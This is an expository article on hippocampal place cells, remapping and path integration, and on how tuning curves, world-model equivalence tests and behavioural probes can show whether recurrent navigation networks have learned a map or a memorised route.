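# Place-cell remapping and stable tuning as a test of whether recurrent navigation networks hold a map or a memorised route

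## Place cells, remapping and networks that learn to find their way

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that supports memory and navigation. Each one fires mainly when the animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described eight of these neurons in rats in 1971 and proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a map of space. When a rat enters a different room, some of its place cells fall silent, some silent ones begin to fire, and others fire in a new spot. Neuroscientists call this change remapping. If the first pattern returns when the rat goes back to the first room, they call this reinstatement.

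Kanitscheider and Fiete (2016), in *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses*, trained a network to track its position in simulated rooms and found that its units, like place cells, had stable place fields and remapped between rooms. Engineers also train networks to steer robots and simulated agents through buildings, often without designing a map into them. It is then unclear whether the agent has learned a map or memorised a route. If remapping and stable tuning could distinguish the two, researchers could test an agent by recording its network's activity, much as physiologists record neural activity in rats.

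### From spikes to a rate map

To find a place field, an experimenter needs two recordings on the same clock: the times at which a neuron fired and the position of the animal. Yagishita, Yokoi and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Novelty and Temporal Distance on Postexperience Spike Patterns*, give a typical recipe. They let rats search for chocolate milk in five rooms, ten minutes in each, while a camera on the ceiling tracked the animal 25 times a second. They then divided the floor into squares of 7 cm, counted the spikes $n_i$ that a neuron fired in square $i$, and divided by the time $t_i$ that the rat had spent there:

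$$r_i = \frac{n_i}{t_i}$$

Rats do not cover a floor evenly, so without the division, a neuron with a constant firing rate would appear to have a field wherever the rat spent the most time. Finally, the experimenters smoothed the result by blending each square with its neighbours. This produced a rate map, which they call a "tuning curve map". A tuning curve is the average activity of a neuron or artificial unit as a function of position.

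Not every neuron with an uneven rate map is a place cell. Yagishita and colleagues measured selectivity in bits per spike,

$$I = \sum_i p_i \,\frac{r_i}{r}\, \log_2 \frac{r_i}{r}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of time that the animal spends in square $i$ and $r$ is the neuron's average rate. A neuron that fires equally everywhere scores zero. One that fires evenly in a quarter of the room and nowhere else scores 2 bits, provided the rat spends equal time in all parts. A handful of spikes can look selective by chance, so they also shifted the spike times at random 1,000 times and accepted a neuron only if its real score fell in the top 1% of the shuffled ones. It also had to pass minimum firing rates.

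A rate map can be computed the same way for an artificial unit, using activation in place of firing rate. In both cases the map averages over visits, so it hides differences between them. A splitter cell, whose firing at one spot depends on where the animal came from or is going, can look like an ordinary place cell on a rate map, and pooling data across days hides slow drift in tuning.

### Kinds of remapping

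A rate map describes one cell in one room. To compare rooms, researchers list the firing rates of all recorded cells at one location, which gives a population vector, and correlate it with the vector from another location or room. The amount of change between rooms varies a good deal, and Latuske, Kornienko and colleagues separate several cases in *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin* (2018).

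In global remapping, the two patterns are unrelated. Only a small subset of place cells is active in any one room, a sufficiently different room activates what is effectively a new random subset, and a cell active in both rooms has unrelated fields in them. Robert Muller and John Kubie saw this when they moved rats from a circular enclosure to a rectangular one. In rate remapping, the fields stay where they are and only the strength of firing changes. Stefan Leutgeb and colleagues produced it by changing the colour or shape of the box while keeping it in the same laboratory room. Partial remapping falls between the two, with some cells changing their fields and others keeping them.

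Global remapping attracts interest largely because the set of active cells at a given spot is unique to the room, so it identifies both the room and the position within it. No single cell could do this because, according to *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map*, a given neuron takes part in many maps, and the code for a place therefore lies in the ensemble. A distinct pattern emerges within minutes of a rodent's entry into a new setting, according to *Place field dynamics in retrosplenial cortex compared to hippocampus*. However, remapping describes averaged place fields. In *Remapping revisited*, Fenton (2024) treats the idea that the cells' split-second coordination also reorganises as a separate assumption.

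### Path integration and the need for a map

A brain or a machine can track its location by path integration, or dead reckoning, which means adding up its own movements to get its displacement from the start. This method needs no landmarks. Jain, Jakhalekar and Deshmukh (2017), in *Navigational Strategies and Their Neural Correlates*, cite mother gerbils that find their displaced pups and carry them straight back to the starting point in complete darkness.

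In path integration, every step adds a small error, and nothing in the method removes it. Errors in heading do the most harm because they send all later steps the wrong way. A heading 10 degrees off puts the estimate about 17 cm out after one metre, and rats' head-direction cells, the brain's compass, drift by roughly 5 to 27 degrees a minute without vision. Cheung, Ball and colleagues (2012) used such figures in *Maintaining a Cognitive Map in Darkness* to calculate that path integration from self-motion alone cannot support a stable sense of place for more than two or three minutes, yet rodents keep stable place fields in the dark for over half an hour.

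Cheung and colleagues showed that self-motion and a stored outline of the arena were together enough to correct the drift, both in simulation and on a small robot. Contact with a featureless wall cannot correct it alone, because a touch reveals only that the animal is somewhere along the wall. Recordings are consistent with this. Zhang, Schönfeld and colleagues found in *Spatial representations of place cells in darkness are supported by path integration* (2014) that place cells carried less spatial information after exploration in the dark, but that information from borders kept their fields stable.

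This correction, which navigators call taking a fix, works only if one already has a map that gives the position of the wall or landmark. Robotics calls the task localisation when the map is available beforehand. When it is not, the robot faces simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM: it must work out its own position and the layout of the place at the same time. The difficulty, as *Robotic Contextual Awareness for Human-Robot Collaboration and Environmental Understanding* (2026) puts it, is a co-dependency. Accurate localisation requires an accurate map, and a consistent map requires accurate localisation. The standard probability model makes this visible. With positions $x$, map $M$, movement commands $u$ and sensor readings $z$,

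$$P(x_{0:t}, M, z_{1:t} \mid u_{1:t}) = P(x_0)\,P(M)\prod_{k=1}^{t} P(x_k \mid x_{k-1}, u_k)\prod_{k=1}^{t} P(z_k \mid x_k, M)$$

The first product represents path integration and its noise. The second scores each sensor reading and depends on both position and map. If the robot detects a wall half a metre early, either its estimated position or the wall's position on the map is wrong, and it takes many readings from different positions to tell which.

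*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) traces early SLAM programs to the late 1980s. These programs kept a single list of the robot's pose (three numbers) and the coordinates of all $N$ landmarks (two numbers each), along with a $(3+2N)\times(3+2N)$ table that recorded how the uncertainties in these values were correlated. With this table, seeing one landmark again also improved the estimates of others. The table grows with the square of the number of landmarks, and later methods were largely attempts to avoid this growth. A programmer can open such a system and read the map from its list of coordinates, but a trained network provides no such list.

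### Weights, hidden states and what a network outputs

A recurrent network is an artificial neural network that feeds its own activity back into itself. At each time step it combines the new observation $z_t$ with the activity left over from the step before:

$$h_t = F_\theta(h_{t-1}, z_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, a vector of numbers that the network carries forward in time, and $\theta$ stands for the weights, the connection strengths that training adjusts. A simple recurrent network tends to lose information after a few dozen steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, eases this problem with a store $c_t$ and a set of gates:

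$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ take values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication. Where $f_t$ is near 1, the old content is kept, and where $i_t$ is near 0, almost none of the new content $g_t$ is added. Both $c_t$ and $h_t$ count as hidden state because both pass to the next step. Other recurrent designs also rescale the old memory and add to it, according to work cited in *Remember Where You Walk* (2026), which applies such a memory to legged robots.

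Training changes a recurrent network's weights over many thousands of trials. In a typical test, the experimenter then freezes the weights, so only the hidden state changes during an episode (one run of the task). Anything the network retains about a building it enters for the first time must therefore be in the hidden state. This can be enough for rapid adaptation. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave trained agents several attempts at an unfamiliar maze, with the weights frozen and the hidden state carried over between attempts. The agents typically began to solve the maze after a few attempts, and their hidden states then settled into a closed loop that repeated with each run. Such a loop might contain a good deal of spatial knowledge or little beyond the path just rehearsed, so adaptation through the hidden state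 is not in itself evidence of a map.

It also matters whether the network uses its hidden state to estimate position, as a localiser does, or to choose actions such as turning left, going forward or stopping, as a policy does. The network of Kanitscheider and Fiete is a localiser. As a simulated rat ran along random paths, the network received noisy signals about speed, heading and occasional contact with walls, and two output units gave the estimated coordinates. The network did not choose the rat's movements, so "recurrent SLAM policy" is not an accurate name for it. That phrase combines two lines of work, the recurrent localiser and the end-to-end policy, which turns sensor readings directly into movement. According to *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation* (2025), an end-to-end policy has to learn implicitly the mapping that classical systems carry out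 explicitly. Active SLAM formally connects the two, because the robot also chooses its movements, partly for the information they will bring. *SLAM as a Stochastic Control Problem with Partial Information* (Gusija, Alajaji and Yüksel, 2026) treats it as a decision problem of this sort.

Findings about networks trained to localise do not necessarily apply to networks trained to navigate. A localiser is trained to output accurate coordinates, so its hidden state should be related to position. A policy is rewarded for reaching its goal, which it may be able to do by habit, though its hidden state may well contain position too. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) tested an LSTM policy for a simulated drone using linear probes, which are simple readouts fitted to the frozen hidden state. The probes recovered the drone's current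 position with a score of 0.80 to 0.86 and its next action with a score of 0.91. A unit in a policy that seems to signal a place may therefore instead signal what the agent is about to do there.

### Three things a navigator might have learned

A map and a memorised route are only two of at least three possibilities, and leaving out the third causes confusion later.

The agent may have memorised a route by storing a link from recent observations or steps to the next action. *The Map's Design* illustrates this simplest kind of navigation with a chain of landmarks that runs from the brick house to the tin shed, the wooden fence and then the apple tree.

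A recurrent navigation network may have memorised a single room, whose layout training has fixed in the weights. For example, a cleaning robot trained in one flat can cross it from any corner to any other but gets lost in the flat upstairs.

The network may instead build a map in its hidden state during the episode. For example, a robot enters an unfamiliar office, wanders for ten minutes, and then returns to the entrance along a corridor it has not used before.

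A memorised room is easy to mistake for a memorised route or a map built on the spot. Edward Tolman, who introduced the idea of a cognitive map in 1948, meant a store of relative locations that an animal can use flexibly for tasks other than the one it learned. A memorised room may meet that standard in the original room and fail only when the walls change. A localiser cannot have a memorised route in the strict sense, because it takes no actions and random paths contain no fixed route to memorise. The network that started the discussion could therefore have either a memorised room or a map built on the spot, while a policy could have any of the three. A single agent might also combine them, with a habit for the daily trip and something more map-like elsewhere.

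Someone interpreting a trained agent needs to know what it will do outside the conditions of its training. If a door on the usual path is locked, an agent with a memorised route has no stored response to what it meets next and could resume the route only by luck. An agent with a memorised room or a map could in principle find a detour, if it registers the obstacle and can use the layout to plan. In a new building, a memorised room is useless or worse, because the network may treat the new corridors as the old ones. Only an agent that builds its map as it goes should improve with exploration there.

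All three agents can do well in the training building, so scores there can't distinguish them, which is a reason to examine their internal states. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that the recurrent states of foraging agents encoded their position relative to the origin, up to 50 to 100 time steps into the past and future, which was not apparent from performance figures. But Cheung and colleagues had already warned against reading too much into such a result. They discuss an insect-inspired model that handles shortcuts and homing with separate modules, one for path integration and others for landmarks, and no unified map. An observer could still work out the animal's position from those modules. They call such decodable position "map information", and it does not guarantee a cognitive map.

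## What a map predicts and what a memorised route predicts

An observer can decode position from the activity of an agent that has no map, so a useful definition of a map must require more than decodable position. One approach is to examine which moves the agent treats as possible from its current position before looking at its activity.

### Same place, same future

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives such a definition for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In a street grid, for example, the state is the driver's destination and current intersection, and a history is the list of turns so far. Many histories lead to the same intersection, and the legal onward routes from there are the same whichever way the driver came.

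Let $q(s)$ be the state to which history $s$ leads, and $L(s)$ the set of continuations that a model accepts after $s$. A model that has recovered the street grid accepts exactly the legal continuations after every history. It follows that

$$L(s_1)=L(s_2)\iff q(s_1)=q(s_2)$$

A model makes a compression error when it accepts different continuations after two histories that end in the same state, and a distinction error when it fails to separate two histories that end in different states.

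Checking only the next move misses most such errors. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 disks high, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though it has no information about the board. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two truly different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one but not the other, though that sequence may be long.

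They then trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan's network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A transformer uses the whole sequence at each step instead of carrying a hidden state forward, but the definition applies to it equally well. Each model learned to predict the next turn from one of three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths computed with perturbed street lengths, or random walks.

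| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded by a linear probe | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid rides when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Perturbed shortest paths | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

The shortest-path model found a shortest path for 97% of origins and destinations that it had never seen paired, so it had done more than memorise rides. But it treated two histories ending in the same state as equivalent only about a tenth of the time, and its routes failed after a few detours. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, the map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. A map reconstructed from correct routes with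 errors added at the same rate was much closer to Manhattan, so occasional errors do not explain the result.

The probe scores matter most for anyone who records from networks, because probes could decode position more than 90% of the time in models that failed badly on compression. The score also depends on which probe is used. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) probed a video model that has to remember moving blocks outside the camera's view. A probe that read one memory cell at a time located 66% of the hidden blocks, while a larger probe that read the whole memory located 89%.

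Later work has improved on the taxi models and found another possible cause for some of their errors. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used much deeper networks, on the grounds that depth helps a transformer keep track of its position. According to *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training a model to predict several turns at once raised compression precision. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) traced part of the poor performance to models losing track of where they are. Across seven ranges of distance to the goal, compression scores fell as illegal moves rose, with a correlation of −0.957. One intervention raised compression from 0.524 to 0.691 and success on detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. A driver with a perfect street map can still take illegal turns when lost, so a failed detour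 does not prove that a model lacks a map.

### Where tuning and equivalence come apart

Compression resembles stable tuning. If a unit has the same place field however the agent arrived, the network seems to treat those histories as leading to the same place. Distinction resembles remapping, in which the network responds differently to two rooms. Both comparisons are useful but inexact, and they fail in different ways.

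A recurrent network's future outputs depend only on its hidden state and the inputs still to come. If two routes leave it in the same hidden state, it must treat them alike from then on, so identical states guarantee compression. Compression is also possible without identical states, because some units may retain a trace of the route that no later output uses. Distinction between two rooms requires different hidden states, but different states do not guarantee it, because the outputs may not depend on the difference. The difference can also be small. A single unit that signalled "room B" would be enough, even if every place field stayed where it was, so global remapping is a much larger change than distinction requires.

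Stable tuning is also a much weaker condition than an identical hidden state, because experimenters measure it by averaging activity over many visits, usually for one unit at a time.

A correct model should also sometimes have two codes for one location. Duvelle, Grieves and van der Meer (2023), in *Temporal context and latent state inference in the hippocampal splitter signal*, discuss the T-maze task in which a rat must alternate between left and right arms. On the shared central stem, the rat's location is the same on every trial, but the rewarded arm changes. The state consists of both location and rewarded arm, so a splitter cell on the stem may be encoding a distinction that the task requires. Route-dependent firing counts as a failure to compress only where the route has no bearing on what comes next.

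Duvelle and colleagues add that labels for task states need no geometry. The labels only have to distinguish state A from state B, whereas a spatial code must also allow some comparison of distances. Similarly, a network can label two rooms correctly without representing how the places within either room connect.

### Remapping as inference about the room

Why should a change of wall colour sometimes leave place fields alone and sometimes replace the whole pattern? Sanders, Wilson and Gershman (2020), in *Hippocampal remapping as hidden state inference*, propose that remapping follows the animal's belief about which room it is in. The room's identity is hidden in the sense that no single cue settles it. The animal combines the cues $y$ with its prior expectation of each room $c$ by Bayes' rule:

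$$P(c\mid y)\propto P(y\mid c)\,P(c)$$

Take two rooms, A and B, which the animal visits equally often, and three independent cues: wall colour, smell and floor texture. Each cue has its A form with probability 0.8 in room A and 0.2 in room B. If the animal meets all three in their A form,

$$P(A\mid y)=\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3+0.2^3}=\frac{0.512}{0.520}\approx 0.985$$

If one of the three cues has its B form, the probability of room A drops to 0.80, and if two do, it drops to 0.20. An animal that has spent nine out of ten sessions in room B would start with a prior of 0.1 for room A, so three A cues would raise the probability only to about 0.88.

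Sanders and colleagues assume that each hidden state has its own map and that the brain activates each map in proportion to the probability of its state. At a probability of 0.985, the map of room A is almost the only one active. At 0.80, the two maps mix, which an experimenter would record as partial remapping. In this theory, global, partial and rate remapping are points on one scale of certainty, though Sanders and colleagues describe the boundaries between them as heuristic.

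The animal must also decide whether it has entered a room it has never visited. The model handles this with a prior that allows new states but favours a small total number. In one simulation, Sanders and colleagues gave the model 20 observations of a room with four cues and then altered some of the cues. When one or two cues changed, the model assigned nearly equal probability to the old room and a new one. When all four changed, it assigned a higher probability to a new room. Because the prior favours few states, the model also predicts that two similar rooms will share a map at first and get separate maps only as evidence builds up.

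Running direction can act as a cue. When Sanders and colleagues fed the model directions from an animal that shuttled back and forth, they formed two clusters and the model favoured two states. Directions from random foraging formed no clusters, and the model favoured one state. The way an animal usually moves can therefore produce direction-dependent fields in a room that looks the same throughout.

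The theory gives good reason to expect both remapping and reinstatement, because the old map should return when the old cues do. But the calculation doesn't use the layout of a room. A program that sorted photographs by room could compute the same probabilities, and its units would remap if each room had its own arbitrary set of active units. Remapping is therefore better evidence that a network has identified the room than that it has learned how places in the room connect.

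A memory of the recent past could also explain some of the same signals. On the stem of a T-maze, a fading trace of the last arm visited should separate left and right trials most strongly at the base of the stem and less towards the choice point. A discrete state such as "left is rewarded next" should separate them equally along the whole stem. In their review, Duvelle and colleagues found that the graded strength of the splitter signal supports the trace, that its dependence on the task supports state inference, and that neither theory accounts for all the data.

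### An algorithm that splits and merges contexts

An agent can use Bayes' rule to infer which room it is in, but the rule does not specify how the agent could learn a room's layout. *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that learns the layout from only a stream of observations and actions.

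Many places look alike, which is a problem for a model that uses only the current observation. If an agent has experienced the sequences A, C, E and B, C, D, such a model will also predict A, C, D, because at C it has no record of what came before. Giving C several copies, or clones, solves this. One clone follows A and leads to E, and another follows B and leads to D. All the clones respond to the same observation and differ only in the contexts that learning ties them to.

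Let $x_n$ be the observation at step $n$, $a_n$ the action, $z_n$ the active clone and $C(x)$ the set of clones of observation $x$. The model gives a sequence the probability

$$P(x_{1:N},a_{1:N-1})=\sum_{z_{1:N}}P(z_1)\prod_{n=2}^{N}P(a_{n-1},z_n\mid z_{n-1})$$

The sum runs over every sequence of clones that could have produced what the agent saw, with each $z_n$ taken from $C(x_n)$. The programmer fixes the number of clones for each observation in advance. Learning alternates between estimating which clones were active along the recorded sequence and adjusting the transition probabilities to fit those estimates. Because clones are limited, the algorithm has to merge contexts that lead to the same future observations and split those that lead to different ones.

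The learned transitions form a graph, with clones as nodes and actions as links. To plan, the algorithm fixes the current clone and the goal, spreads activation forward through the graph until it reaches the goal, and works backward to recover the actions. If an obstacle blocks a planned step, the agent can search again from its current position.

George and colleagues tested this in a room with 48 locations but only four floor colours. The algorithm recovered the layout after a random walk of 50,000 steps. In another test, it learned two partly overlapping rooms from separate walks and joined them into one graph, so it could plan routes between parts of the two rooms that no single walk had connected. It also represented the overlap separately from an identical-looking patch elsewhere.

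The algorithm also remaps. George and colleagues trained one graph on five rooms that contained the same 25 observations in different arrangements, without marking the switches between rooms. After full training, each room had largely its own set of active clones, as in global remapping. After partial training, the rooms still shared many clones, as in partial remapping, and adding uncertainty produced something like rate remapping. Here remapping accompanies a usable map, since the same clones support planning. Researchers have since fitted such graphs to recordings from mice.

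But the same algorithm also learns routes. When George and colleagues trained it on a maze in which the agent followed two habitual paths with a shared stretch, it formed a separate chain of clones for each path, and the clones on the shared stretch behaved like splitter cells. In *Modeling flexible behavior with remapping-based hippocampal sequence learning*, remapping creates two states at one location, depending on where the agent came from, so the agent can choose a different next step in each case. A switch between patterns can therefore support a route as readily as a map, and an observer needs to know which paths the agent had travelled to decide which of the two it supports.

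Graphs of this kind also make it harder to distinguish a memorised room from a map that the agent builds on the spot. In 50,000 steps, the agent visits each of a room's 48 locations about 1,000 times on average, and everything it learns is stored in the transition probabilities, much as a network's training is stored in its weights. But George and colleagues then moved the agent to a room with the same layout and different floor colours. They froze the transitions and let it relearn only which observation belonged to which clone. After walking part of the room's edge, the agent could plan a shortcut across floor that it had never visited. It did this by reusing the memorised layout, which works only if the two rooms' layouts match.

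### Place fields as a by-product of sequences

*Space is a latent sequence* (Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) extends this argument to place fields in general. A clone responds to an observation in the context of the steps that led to it. A place field appears when the experimenter, who knows the agent's true position, plots the clone's activity on a floor plan. The agent has no floor plan, but it can plan without one by following links between clones.

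The sequence account makes different predictions from one in which cells encode coordinates. Raju and colleagues trained a graph in a square room and then tested it in a longer one. Some fields split in two, with one part at the old distance from the left wall and the other at the old distance from the right. The left part was stronger when the agent came from the left, and likewise for the right. Recordings from rats show a similar pattern. On the sequence account, the fields split because the steps that used to lead to one spot now lead to two, depending on which wall the agent started from.

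A second test uses two identical rooms. After training in rooms that had the same orientation and were joined by a corridor, clones fired at matching spots in both. In the terms used above, this is a distinction error, although each field on its own would look stable. But when the rooms faced opposite ways and the connection between them was asymmetric, further training gave most clones a field in only one room.

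Locked doors make it harder to infer a map from place fields. Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, recorded from rats in a maze of four rooms with doors that the experimenters could lock. The rats adapted their routes, but their place fields did not remap. Raju and colleagues reproduced this by editing the links in a trained graph to match the locked doors. The planned routes changed, but the fields stayed the same because a locked door removes only a few of the many sequences that lead to each spot. In such a model, the activity of the cells represents location and the links between cells represent the connections between places, so a recording of tuning curves misses the connections. Since Raju and colleagues made the edits by hand, the simulation does not explain how an animal registers that a door is shut.

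Place fields can form with even less structure. In *Time Makes Space*, Wang, Di Tullio and colleagues (2025) found that place fields emerged in a recurrent network trained only to reconstruct noisy and incomplete sensory experiences from simulated walks, with a limit on its total activity.

In another theory, the successor representation, place fields depend on habit. A cell's activity reflects how often the places it stands for have followed the current one. If a rat has turned left on 70% of its trials, the code at the junction gives the left arm 70% of the weight. Such an agent has information about what leads where, but its past choices set the weights, and Duvelle and colleagues note that these running totals adapt slowly when the environment changes. *The hippocampus as a generative model* points out that the theory also lacks inference about hidden causes, which Sanders and colleagues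 believe drives remapping. Such an agent falls between a memorised route and a map, and its tuning curves alone may not reveal which it is closer to.

### What success at many goals implies

If tuning is weak evidence, an agent's performance may be better. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, whatever its design. By a model they mean an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. They consider agents that pursue goals made of up to $n$ successive subgoals and succeed at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. From the choices of such an agent, an observer can recover every transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

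$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a door that opens on half of all pushes and an agent with $\delta=0$, the bound is 0.10 at $n=51$ and 0.05 at $n=201$.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets and learns from its choices, without needing to look inside it. Suppose the observer wants to know how often a push opens the door. If the agent turns left first, it achieves its goal when at most $k$ of its next 20 pushes succeed. If it turns right first, it needs more than $k$ successes. A competent agent picks the likelier option. As the observer raises $k$, the agent's first move switches from right to left, and a switch at $k=14$ implies that the door opens on roughly 70% of pushes.

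Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random world of 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered model's average error was low and shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

The theorem's implications for navigation networks are narrower than its title suggests. It applies only to agents that are competent at many goals, and a policy trained to reach one destination may lack that competence. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimising only the immediate result of its next action need not contain any model. The theorem covers a single environment, so it does not distinguish an agent that has memorised one room from one that can map new rooms. It shows that the information exists, but not that the agent uses it to plan or that any unit has a place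 field.

The original proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world, which a robot in a corridor does not. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption and allows agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half. The extension holds for goals that refer to true states, such as being in the north-east office, but not for goals that refer only to observations, such as seeing a red door. Cifuentes gives the extreme case of a world where everything looks the same, in which an agent could satisfy every goal about observations without knowing anything about the layout.

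### A stable field that depends on the route

Physiologists often check a place field with a split-half test, in which they divide the visits into two halves, compute a rate map from each and correlate the two maps. A high correlation shows that the field did not arise from a few chance spikes, but not that the unit responds to the place.

A unit might fire at a junction only when the agent arrives from the west, with activity 1 on those visits and 0 on all others. Suppose the agent passes the junction 200 times, 190 from the west and 10 from the east. A random half of the visits contains about 95 arrivals from the west, so the unit's average activity at the junction is about 0.95 in each half, and the two averages usually differ by only a few hundredths. If the unit is silent elsewhere, the rate maps from the two halves are almost perfectly correlated. A true place unit, with activity 1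 on every visit, would average 1.00 in both halves, and with ordinary noise nobody could tell the two units apart.

Sorting the visits by route separates the two units. The first unit averages 1 on arrivals from the west and 0 on arrivals from the east, while the genuine place unit averages 1 on both. Ten arrivals from the east are enough, even with noisy units. If a place unit had a 50% chance of staying silent on each visit, it would be silent on all ten only once in 1,024 cases. The test needs some visits by the rarer route, so if an agent always takes its habitual path, an experimenter may have to start it from the east.

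### What each signature is worth

An observation supports one account over another only so far as it is more probable under the first. For a piece of evidence $E$,

$$\frac{P(\text{map}\mid E)}{P(\text{route}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{map})}{P(E\mid\text{route})}\times\frac{P(\text{map})}{P(\text{route})}$$

Remapping strikingly resembles what the hippocampus does, but a plain behavioural test can be much stronger evidence that an agent has a map. Some invented percentages illustrate why. Suppose that 95% of agents with a map remap between two rooms, and that 85% of agents with memorised routes also do so because the rooms look different. The ratio of these percentages is 1.12, so an observer who thought an agent was 50% likely to have a map should raise that to about 53% after seeing it remap. Now suppose that 80% of agents with a map find their way round a new obstacle, and that 5% of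 agents with memorised routes do so by luck. The ratio is 16, so seeing an agent succeed should raise the observer's estimate from 50% to about 94%.

An observer also cannot simply multiply the ratios for remapping and stable tuning, because units that respond to the current view could produce both. The view changes between rooms and repeats within a room, so these units would remap between rooms and keep stable fields, even in a room that is new to the network. Tests in untrained rooms with frozen weights rule out a layout stored in training, but they need to include approaches from different directions so that the view at a given spot varies.

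If two rooms look identical, an agent can tell them apart only by keeping track of how it got there. No agent can do better than chance at identifying the room if the experimenter resets its memory and places it there with no other cue.

Preserved geometry is a subtler sign of a map. Two maps may use unrelated sets of units and still have the same neighbouring places and the same distances between places. This would suggest that the network applies one general scheme for space to each new room. How much of the geometry to expect depends on the kind of map. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* contrasts a cognitive map, which has ordinary distances, with a cognitive graph, in which the distance between two places is the number of links between them. A graph could preserve neighbours from room to room without preserving angles or lengths in metres.

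For the remaining signature, an experimenter overwrites an agent's hidden state with the pattern from another place, or transplants another agent's memory into it, and watches where it goes. If its behaviour follows the imposed pattern, the agent was using that information. An agent that memorised a route also passes a simple version of this test, because giving it the pattern for step five makes it perform step five. The test better distinguishes a map from a memorised route when the agent needs a path it has never taken to reach the goal from the imposed position.

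The table is written for policies. For a network that only estimates its position, the memorised-route column does not apply, and "behaviour" means the coordinates the network outputs.

| Signature | Memorised route | Memorised room | Map built during the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same field by any route | Not expected, unless the current view alone drives the unit | Expected, unless the task depends on the route | Expected after exploration, with the same exception |
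| Remapping with reinstatement | Expected if the rooms look different or call for different routes | Expected between rooms that were both in training | Expected, if the memory lasts or the cues bring the pattern back |
| Both in untrained rooms, with fixed weights | Possible through units driven by the view, but not with the same field by any route | Not expected beyond view-driven units; the old layout may reappear in the wrong room | Expected |
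| Separation of identical-looking rooms | Only if the recent steps into the rooms differ | Possible if training included both and the way in differs | Expected if the agent tracked its movement from one to the other |
| Response to a closed door | Fields may stay the same; no planned detour | Fields may stay the same; a detour if the agent registers the door and plans with the layout | The same as for a memorised room, but also in new buildings |
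| Preserved geometry between maps | At most the order of places along a path | Possible between trained rooms | Expected in new rooms if one general scheme serves them all; a graph may preserve only neighbours |
| Behaviour that follows an imposed pattern | The agent performs the next step of the stored route | The agent can reach the goal by an unpractised path in the trained room | The agent can do so in a room it has only just explored |

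## Rodent recordings: what makes place cells remap

Under the hidden-state account, remapping follows an animal's belief about which room it is in, so it should depend on more than how much the scene has changed. Physiologists have tested this in rats and mice by recording from the same cells while changing the box, the room, the lights or the doors.

### A new box in the old room, and the old box in a new room

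Latuske and colleagues review the experiment that separated rate remapping from global remapping. In one condition, the experimenters kept the box in the same place in one room but changed its walls from black to white, or its shape from square to circular. In the other, the rats foraged in identical black square boxes in two different rooms. The experimenters recorded 330 cells in CA3 and 487 in CA1, two neighbouring parts of the hippocampus, from ten rats. CA3 cells have many connections with one another, while CA1 cells have fewer.

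For each cell, the experimenters correlated the two rate maps, which shows whether the fields moved regardless of how strongly the cell fired. They also compared the cell's average firing rates. The population vector correlation is sensitive to both kinds of change. These are the medians, with CA3 first and CA1 second:

| Comparison | Correlation of rate maps | Change in firing rate | Population vector correlation |
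|---|---|---|---|
| Same box, same room | 0.94 / 0.88 | 1.3-fold / 1.3-fold | 0.91 / 0.83 |
| Black and white box, same room | 0.82 / 0.78 | 3.9-fold / 1.5-fold | 0.58 / 0.73 |
| Round and square box, same room | 0.83 / 0.65 | 6.9-fold / 1.9-fold | 0.24 / 0.57 |
| Same box, two rooms | −0.10 / 0.00 | 61.6-fold / 2.4-fold | −0.03 / 0.25 |

CA3 place cells kept the same map when the box's appearance changed, although their firing rates changed greatly. They formed a new map when a box that looked the same stood in another room. The rooms differed, so the cells may well have been responding to cues. But cues to the box's location affected the place fields much more than the box's appearance did.

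CA1 remapped less than CA3, a difference that *Distinct ensemble codes in hippocampal areas CA3 and CA1* (2004) also reports. Each room activated a distinct set of CA3 cells however similar the boxes were, while the sets of active CA1 cells overlapped, and overlapped more in similar boxes. CA1 can also remap more than CA3. Latuske and colleagues describe a circular track on which experimenters rotated the nearby cues one way and the distant cues the other way. CA3 fields tended to rotate with the nearby cues, while CA1 reorganised more. A description of hippocampal remapping is therefore incomplete unless it names the region recorded.

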